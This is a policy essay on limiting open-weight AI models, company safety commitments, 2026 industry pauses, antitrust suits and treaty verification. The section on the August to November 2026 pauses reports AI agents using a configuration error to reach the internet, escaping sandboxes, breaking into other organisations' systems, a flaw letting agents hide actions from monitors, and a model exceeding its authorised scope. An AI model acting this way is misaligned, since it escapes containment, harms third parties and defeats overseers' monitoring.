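The chairmen worry about hidden flaws as well as dependence. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects evidence of such flaws. In a 2025 government test, AI agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that one DeepSeek model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet.

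These are real reasons for a bank or a power company to be careful, but they don't show that open weights are the problem. In the same government test, an open-weight model from OpenAI resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The tests also cover models that newer ones have replaced. The Manhattan Institute knows of no public evidence that China has planted a hidden weakness in a model, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says nobody has backed the fear of such sabotage with solid evidence. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such a weakness would be very hard to find.

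Companies can reduce some of these risks themselves. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted and checks it before acting on it. A security standard for all models in sensitive systems would also protect against carelessly built American models, whereas a ban on Chinese models would not.

A ban on use would do very little to stop attackers. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would keep the weights they have and download new ones. The House report describes a series of attacks in late September and early October 2026, in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on using DeepSeek would not have deterred the attacker, who was already breaking the law. According to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026),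 downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce even inside the United States.

### A gap of months

How much any limit on open-weight models can achieve depends on how far they trail closed ones. Mozilla reports that Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, puts the average gap at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. On that measure, the length of the tasks closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, when the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours.

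For hacking, the gap seems to be slightly longer but is shrinking. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found the best open Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. In an example from the House report that fits these figures, an American developer said in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer is a competitor, and an American government agency confirmed only that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, not that it equals Mythos Preview.

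These gaps compare only models that outsiders can test. Closed developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so their actual lead over open-weight models is longer. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months, a four-month gap becomes seven months.

If a closed American model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight Chinese model would have it between May and August, given the gap of four to seven months that the UK institute measured. A US ban on publishing the weights of models with that ability would therefore delay open access to it by at most four to seven months, and only if an American company would otherwise have published an equally capable model before the Chinese one appeared. At present, no American company seems likely to do so. American open-weight models are weaker than the best Chinese ones, and the leading American laboratories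 keep even their older models closed, according to the Manhattan Institute.

| Limit | Effect on misuse | Effect on American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing American weights | None while Chinese models are better, otherwise a delay of months | Fewer American open models, so more reliance on Chinese or closed ones |
| Ban on using Chinese weights | Very little | Higher costs or weaker models |
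| Both bans | Still little | Reliance on a few closed developers |
| A limit that China also keeps | Possibly a long delay | Reliance on a few closed developers |

The two bans together are the worst combination for competition, and attackers could still use whatever models Chinese developers publish. Lambert and Xu (2026) argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that limits on open models in America would also push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

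To lengthen the gap, a government has to slow the developers who publish weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if applied at the right points. Controls could apply to chips or to the answers of American models, which Chinese developers use for distillation. Unlike a ban on use, such controls would delay attackers' access to new models as well as start-ups' access.

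But a longer gap also increases concentration. If open models were 12 months behind instead of four, defenders would have three times as long to prepare, but closed developers could also charge more because customers would have no good substitute. A government can't give defenders more time this way without adding to closed developers' pricing power, unless it gives more people access to the closed models in the meantime.

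### Exemptions and mandates for openness

Article 53 of the EU AI Act makes open release slightly easier. If developers of a general-purpose model publish its weights under a free licence, along with information about its design and use, they don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build products on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

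The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption is therefore unlikely to have spread a dangerous ability so far. It spares developers some paperwork on models well below the frontier, and few companies would give away a valuable model to avoid that.

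The danger could grow without any change in the law. As algorithms improve, developers may within a few years be able to match a model trained with 10^25 operations while using fewer. The exemption would then cover the newer model, unless the European Commission changed the threshold or used its power to classify the model as a systemic risk anyway. Either step would help only if the Commission took it before the model's release.

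The Act's condition of a free licence may also favour Chinese developers. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese ones use one of two standard free licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Some American developers add their own conditions and may not qualify. Legislators almost certainly did not intend to favour Chinese companies, but the duties involved are too light for the advantage to matter much.

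The Manhattan Institute wants to go much further than Europe. American developers are asking Congress for an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute would require any company using this exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American models, and competition among companies hosting them would push prices towards the cost of computing.

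This is an ingenious answer to the concentration view, because companies would have to give something to their competitors in exchange for permission to cooperate. But it also creates a new risk that companies will publish dangerous models. Suppose five companies each publish two models a year, and evaluators overlook a dangerous ability in one model out of fifty. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 18%. The developer could correct the mistake afterwards if the model were closed. A schedule also puts pressure on evaluators, since a company that fails a test misses its deadline and may lose its legal protection.

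How much harm a mistake would do depends on what is already available. If a Chinese open-weight model has the same ability, publishing an American one adds almost no danger. The institute admits that its releases must be good enough to beat Chinese models but safe enough to publish, and calls the range between the two narrow. Anything that makes an American model better than the best Chinese one might also make it more useful to an attacker. The range would be wider if the American models competed on price, reliability and resistance to hijacking, which help customers much more than criminals.

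The House committees' programme carries a similar risk, because public computing power and access to closed models would help American open-weight developers catch up with the frontier. If they caught up completely, defenders would lose the months in which they now have the best models to themselves.

### Irreversible release and a single switch

The argument for restricting AI first and relaxing the rules later is stronger for open-weight models than for AI in general. Recalling published weights is impossible, not just politically difficult, and a single capable group among millions of users may be enough to cause a disaster.

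Defenders of open models answer that relying on closed ones is also dangerous and hard to reverse. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* warns of dependence on a single supplier "that lets one government switch off national capability overnight". The American order of June 2026, which cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models, made this a practical concern. Developers of closed models can also limit what their customers do. Lambert and Xu point out that Anthropic reduced its most advanced model's abilities when people used it to improve someone else's model. This closely resembles the division between insiders and outsiders that Howard described.

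They also argue that openness makes software safer because more people can look for faults. This works less well for AI models than for ordinary programs, because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. Outsiders can experiment on open weights and retrain them, as the researchers in Semafor's article did to undo censorship in Chinese models, but they can't repair the copies that other people have already downloaded.

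The most common objection to any limit is that someone else will publish anyway. This is a good argument against a limit in one country while Chinese developers keep publishing. But every developer, including the Chinese ones, can make the same argument about the others, so it can't show that the world is better off when they all publish. As with the two racing states, the solution would be a limit that binds everyone.

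Moderates on each side are closer than the public argument suggests. Amodei rejects a ban, and the start-ups' letter accepts limits where publication itself is dangerous. They still differ about who bears the burden of proof. Under the letter's principle, a developer may publish unless the government shows a material risk, whereas compulsory testing requires the developer to show first that the model is acceptable. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which is likely to be common, the letter's principle permits publication and compulsory testing prevents it. Someone who fears irreversible misuse more than irreversible concentration has reason to prefer compulsory testing, at least for the few most capable models.

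### Evidence on misuse and defence

The most useful evidence would be records of attacks that include which model the attacker used and whether another would have worked. The break-ins at South Korean banks are evidence against open weights only if the attacker could not have done the same with a closed model, a stolen account or an older tool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models, so keeping weights closed does not prevent every AI attack. If most serious attacks in the next few years come through closed models, limits on open ones would prevent few of them.

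In September, Zhipu's model gave everyone an ability that only a few companies had in the spring. If successful attacks of the kind it enables rose soon afterwards, restricting it had probably protected people. If they didn't, the ability may matter less in practice than in tests, or defenders may have used the five months in between to prepare.

The most useful figure for defence is how quickly software owners fix flaws. Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in January, and an open model can find the same ones later.

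| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Left after four months | Left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62 | 8 |
| 10% | 656 | 478 |

There is little reason to restrict open models further if repairs are fast, because a gap of four months already removes most of the danger. If repairs are slow, three extra months would help, but nearly half the flaws would still be unrepaired after seven months, and the government might achieve more by paying for repairs.

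Researchers should also compare how well defenders work with open and closed models. If closed models kept refusing investigators' requests, as they did Hugging Face's, a limit on open weights would leave investigators without the models they need. Open models would matter less for defence if developers of closed models found a reliable way to exempt verified investigators from those refusals.

The case for limiting open-weight models may differ between hacking and biology. A company can repair its software within weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer. An open model that made biological weapons substantially easier to build would therefore justify a strict limit, even if evidence from cyberattacks favoured openness. Controlled trials could test whether people get much further on the relevant tasks with a model than without it. Evaluators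 would have to run these trials before the model is released, because its weights can't be recalled afterwards.

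## Do companies keep commitments that their rivals do not?

A company that keeps a promise to run a long safety trial before releasing a model loses time, and a rival that skips the trial gains customers. Suppose the trial takes a month and the company loses $100 million in sales, half of which go to the rival. The company bears that loss even if the trial makes everyone safer.

Courts, customers and governments can make it worthwhile for a company to keep a commitment that its rivals do not. If a safety trial costs $100 million and removes a 5% chance of an accident for which a court would make the company pay $1 billion, the trial saves the company $50 million on average, which is too little to justify it. If the trial removes a 10% chance, the company breaks even. Customers might also pay more for a tested model, or a government might refuse to buy untested ones. Without such pressure,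 we should expect companies to keep the promises that are cheap or profitable and to drop or rewrite the expensive ones.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), to protect model weights from theft and to report what their models could and couldn't do, but the White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises.

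In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, which gave 480 combinations of company and item. Two researchers scored each combination separately, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

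The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 items, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four items, or 13%. The companies did much better on some promises than on others:

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 |
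| Shares non-public information on risks with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams all the listed types of risk | 2 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising, but far fewer published safety evaluations, which cost money and may embarrass the company. We would expect this pattern if companies mostly keep commitments that are profitable.

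But a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that did the work and kept quiet got a zero. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average was only 17%. Companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and good security reasons not to explain how, so much of that result is probably silence. (The paper also gives the average as 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one count and full marks in the other.)

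High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although only eight made models that produce them. Even when a company earned its marks, it might have done the same without promising to, so the score doesn't show that the promise changed its behaviour.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete fiercely, so competition did not stop the group from keeping these commitments better than the rest. However, none of the eight commitments required a company to slow down. Large developers could keep them with little sacrifice, so the scores are weak evidence of whether they would keep a more demanding commitment.

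### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

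Refusing to sign the code gives a company only a limited advantage. Meta must still obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe, and it must find another way to show that it does. It may spend more on lawyers than the signatories do. Its refusal would matter more if the Commission failed to enforce the Act against companies that did not sign, because only the signatories would then be bound.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

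Anthropic made a much more demanding promise in September 2023. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise didn't mention competitors. An October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

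Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with several that depend on what competitors do. The strictest apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
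| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match them, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic is level with a careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy's own list and covers the situation that the other three leave out. People who worry about a race fear this situation most.

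Anthropic explains the change with much the same argument that Belrose makes about partial pauses, applied to companies. It adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the promise before it had to pause alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

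Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing would hurt it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the new version, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One commenter on the post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold it to account. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, a company spokesperson pointed out that Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would revise the policy as the field changed.

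Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Dismissing all such promises goes too far. GovAI, a research centre whose first reaction was also rather negative, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The company must also now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway.

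The new promise is more honest than one the company did not intend to keep, but much harder to check. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is "significant", and the policy gives no figure, so an outsider who thinks the company should pause can't easily show that it is wrong about its lead. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

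### The pauses of August to November 2026

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
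|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, aimed at preparing them for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Cyber tests with outside partners and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, by November | Work on its next model | At least six weeks, by its own account |

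OpenAI did security work during its September pause, though outsiders have not confirmed all of it. The company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The testing groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

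OpenAI's competitors did not wait for its pause to end. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. Zuckerberg said that Meta had also held back a model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Anthropic took the lead in September on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of capability. Its best model and OpenAI's were level at 53 points on 7 September, and by the end of the month Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58. The September pause can't explain this, because Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before the pause started. The pause also lasted only eleven days, about 9% of the four months by which closed models lead open-weight ones.

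OpenAI may lose more from holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, it shelved the planned October release in late September after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the model would have retaken the lead, OpenAI gave up far more by holding it back than by pausing for 11 days, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have.

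These episodes show that companies will restrain themselves even if their rivals do not, at least for a few weeks, when their own systems have misbehaved. They are weaker evidence that companies will keep promises that mainly protect other people. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Another incident like this could bring lawsuits, lost customers and a harsher law, so stopping to repair the containment was partly in OpenAI's own interest. A company has much less reason to stop for an unexplained danger that might hurt the whole world in five years.

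Anthropic's conduct is also a reason not to judge companies only by their written policies. The company had cut back its promises before its August pause, and Version 3.0 would probably not have required the pause, since it promises delay only in a few defined situations.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord sets out four layers of control for each company:

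- Monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour, including checks that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team that tests whether this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside.
- A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

This arrangement would be sensible if companies adopted it, and the second and third layers might well have caught some of the weaknesses that led to the summer's break-ins. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. Homeland Security Newswire adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives and is less detailed than the commitments of 2023.

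Wang and colleagues concluded from those earlier commitments that a useful promise should be precise, suited to the company that makes it, and open to public checking. The accord suits its signatories better, since nearly all of them train frontier models, but like the earlier commitments it is imprecise and hard for the public to check. Its auditors report to the company's own board, so researchers scoring the six companies in 2028 might again have to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish. The accord says its measures could later become law, and a legislature could then fill in the missing details.

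### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

If slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, companies could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law usually treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as a cartel. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but it takes a legal risk when it promises a rival to slow down in return for the same promise. Conditional promises of this kind make restraint safe in the race models.

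On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this will make subscriptions less valuable. They cite as evidence the employees' open letter of July and the replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis posted on the day the essay appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

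The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Praising a rival's essay does not clearly commit a company to anything, and the releases of late September look more like competition than collusion. Incidents at each company also contributed to its pause. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, and the plaintiffs will surely want to know what they discussed.

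The case was still in its early stages in mid-November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it from them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether anyone broke the law. Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise it to stay out of joint talks while the case continues.

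Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's public position differs, with Altman saying the company need not wait for an exemption and Lehane saying the current safety talks don't require one.

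Most of the antitrust officials who have spoken publicly are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, expressed the concentration view when he said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these remarks and describes a precedent from 2014, when the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of a particular threat, without breaking the law. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

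Kanter is probably right about most safety work. Two companies that warn each other about a jailbreak are not restricting output. But the 2014 statement does not cover information about output or strategic plans, and an agreement on how fast to develop models or when to release them involves both. A company could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to such an agreement. A favourable answer would be reassuring, but private customers could still sue, as they have already done.

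Congress may solve only the easier problem, which is letting companies share safety information. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American companies. The proposal has gone into the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Such a law would help companies learn from one another's accidents, but it would not let them agree on a pause.

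An exemption that covered a slowdown would need limits, because companies could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Congress could require a government official to attend, make the companies publish what they agreed to, and let the exemption expire after a year or two. It could also confine the agreement to the most capable models.

### Would a binding rule cure the problem or move it abroad?

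A law would solve the legal problem more simply than an exemption, because companies that obey the same statute have not made a deal with one another. The subscribers who are suing say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law would also remove most of the domestic advantage of ignoring safety, if the fines exceeded what a company could gain by breaking it. In its own policy, Anthropic says that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

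Some campaigners want a court to impose the limit. In November 2026, four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under California's unfair competition law. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the nonprofits want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. Four of the five, including SpaceXAI, are also defending themselves against customers who accuse them of agreeing to slow down. If the campaigners won, none of the five could gain on the others by breaking its word, but every developer outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could gain on all of them.

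Whether a rule moves the problem abroad depends partly on whether it covers selling models or training them. The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company offers in Europe, wherever it trained them, so an American developer can't avoid it by moving its laboratory abroad, though it can refuse to sell to Europeans. A limit on training is easier to avoid, because a company can train in another country and sell the model at home unless the law also covers sales. Even a law that covers both can't stop people from downloading model weights that a foreign developer has published.

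How much the rule burdens developers matters at least as much. An audit that costs 0.2% of a large developer's revenue gives it little reason to relocate thousands of employees, and gives a foreign competitor almost no advantage. Developers would have a much stronger reason to avoid a rule that halved the speed of American research. If American models improved half as fast while everyone else kept their pace, a competitor four months behind would catch up in about eight months. A competitor that relies on copying American models would take longer.

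So binding rules work well against unequal compliance when the duty demands little, as with audits and incident reports, or when the companies that matter all depend on the same market. If the rules require a real slowdown, the problem of unequal compliance shifts from companies to governments. The state-run China Daily has already objected to the terms of the slowdown that Amodei proposed, calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei also wants chip controls, which give Beijing little reason to help enforce the limit.

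## Do states cheat on agreements, and would anyone notice?

States sometimes break their agreements in secret, and whether anyone notices depends largely on whether the violation leaves evidence that outsiders can measure. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for 17 years after a treaty against such weapons took effect. Chinese factories used a banned chemical for about five years before scientists announced finding it in the air. An agreement to limit AI would partly resemble both cases, because satellites can detect a large data centre but not what it computes.

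### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme anyway. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines, and used it to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second in command, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, including those in military laboratories.

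Western governments had an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Fifteen years later, in 1994, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

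A defector did more than the accident to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the work in detail. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

Vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs could not show which kind a factory was. Tens of thousands of people kept the weapons work secret for a surprisingly long time, though most knew only their own part of it and few could travel abroad. A secret project to train AI might need far fewer people.

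### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of them is CFC-11, which factories used to make insulating foam, and almost all production was supposed to end by 2010. Governments report their own production, so their reports would not reveal an illegal factory. But CFC-11 leaks into the air, lasts for about fifty years and spreads around the world, so scientists at remote stations can estimate global emissions.

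In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although governments reported almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from downwind stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. They report in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019) that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not trace the rest, partly because many industrial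 regions have no such stations nearby.

China's government acted against illegal producers, and global emissions soon fell. Montzka and colleagues found that they were 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018. The 2019 total of 52,000 tonnes, much of it from old foam and refrigerators, was close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China also returned to roughly their earlier level.

The case is encouraging, but an AI agreement would lack two of its advantages. Beijing had little reason to protect small foam companies, whereas a secret AI project might be run by the government itself. The ozone layer could also tolerate a few years of extra emissions, while a state that trained AI in secret for five years might already have won the AI race.

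### Inspections that show too much

Suppose inspectors must visit 30 military sites to be confident that a country isn't hiding missiles. If the country's generals believe that an enemy who knew about more than 20 of those sites could destroy their forces in a surprise attack, they will refuse the inspections, even if the country has nothing to hide and wants an agreement.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring good enough to detect cheating may also reveal how to attack the country being monitored. Two rivals could both save money by arming less and keeping the same balance between them, but they need such monitoring to trust each other. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that would detect cheating is still safe for the country that allows it.

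One of their cases is Iraq, which obstructed UN inspectors for years although it had destroyed most of its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that the access needed to prove this would also have made Iraq easier to attack. They explain the behavior of the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War the same way. States have other reasons to refuse limits, such as hoping to win, and these are hard to separate from the fear of exposure.

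The theory fits the two treaties well. A station in South Korea that measures CFC-11 can show that some Chinese factories emit it, but reveals almost nothing else about them. Inspectors in a biological laboratory might learn much more than whether it makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological treaty, partly because it feared they would expose its defence secrets and those of its companies.

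To verify an AI agreement, inspectors would need to know what a data centre computes. With full access, however, they could copy the weights of its best model or learn which military systems it runs. The most useful verification methods would therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether a data centre has trained a model above the permitted size, and reveal nothing else. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes only the cost of monitoring in its model and leaves out the added risk of exposing secrets.

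### Counting chips and finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that a state has hidden, and checking what known chips are used for.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them, and three firms supply the fast memory. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip from production to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

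Many advanced AI chips have already left the factory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

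Whether satellites could find such a cluster depends on its size. The table gives sizes in Nvidia H100 chips. Its last two columns assume each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| Chips | Power | What outsiders could see | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 1 month | 7 hours |
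| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Something that fits in a 12-metre container | 80 years | 10 months |

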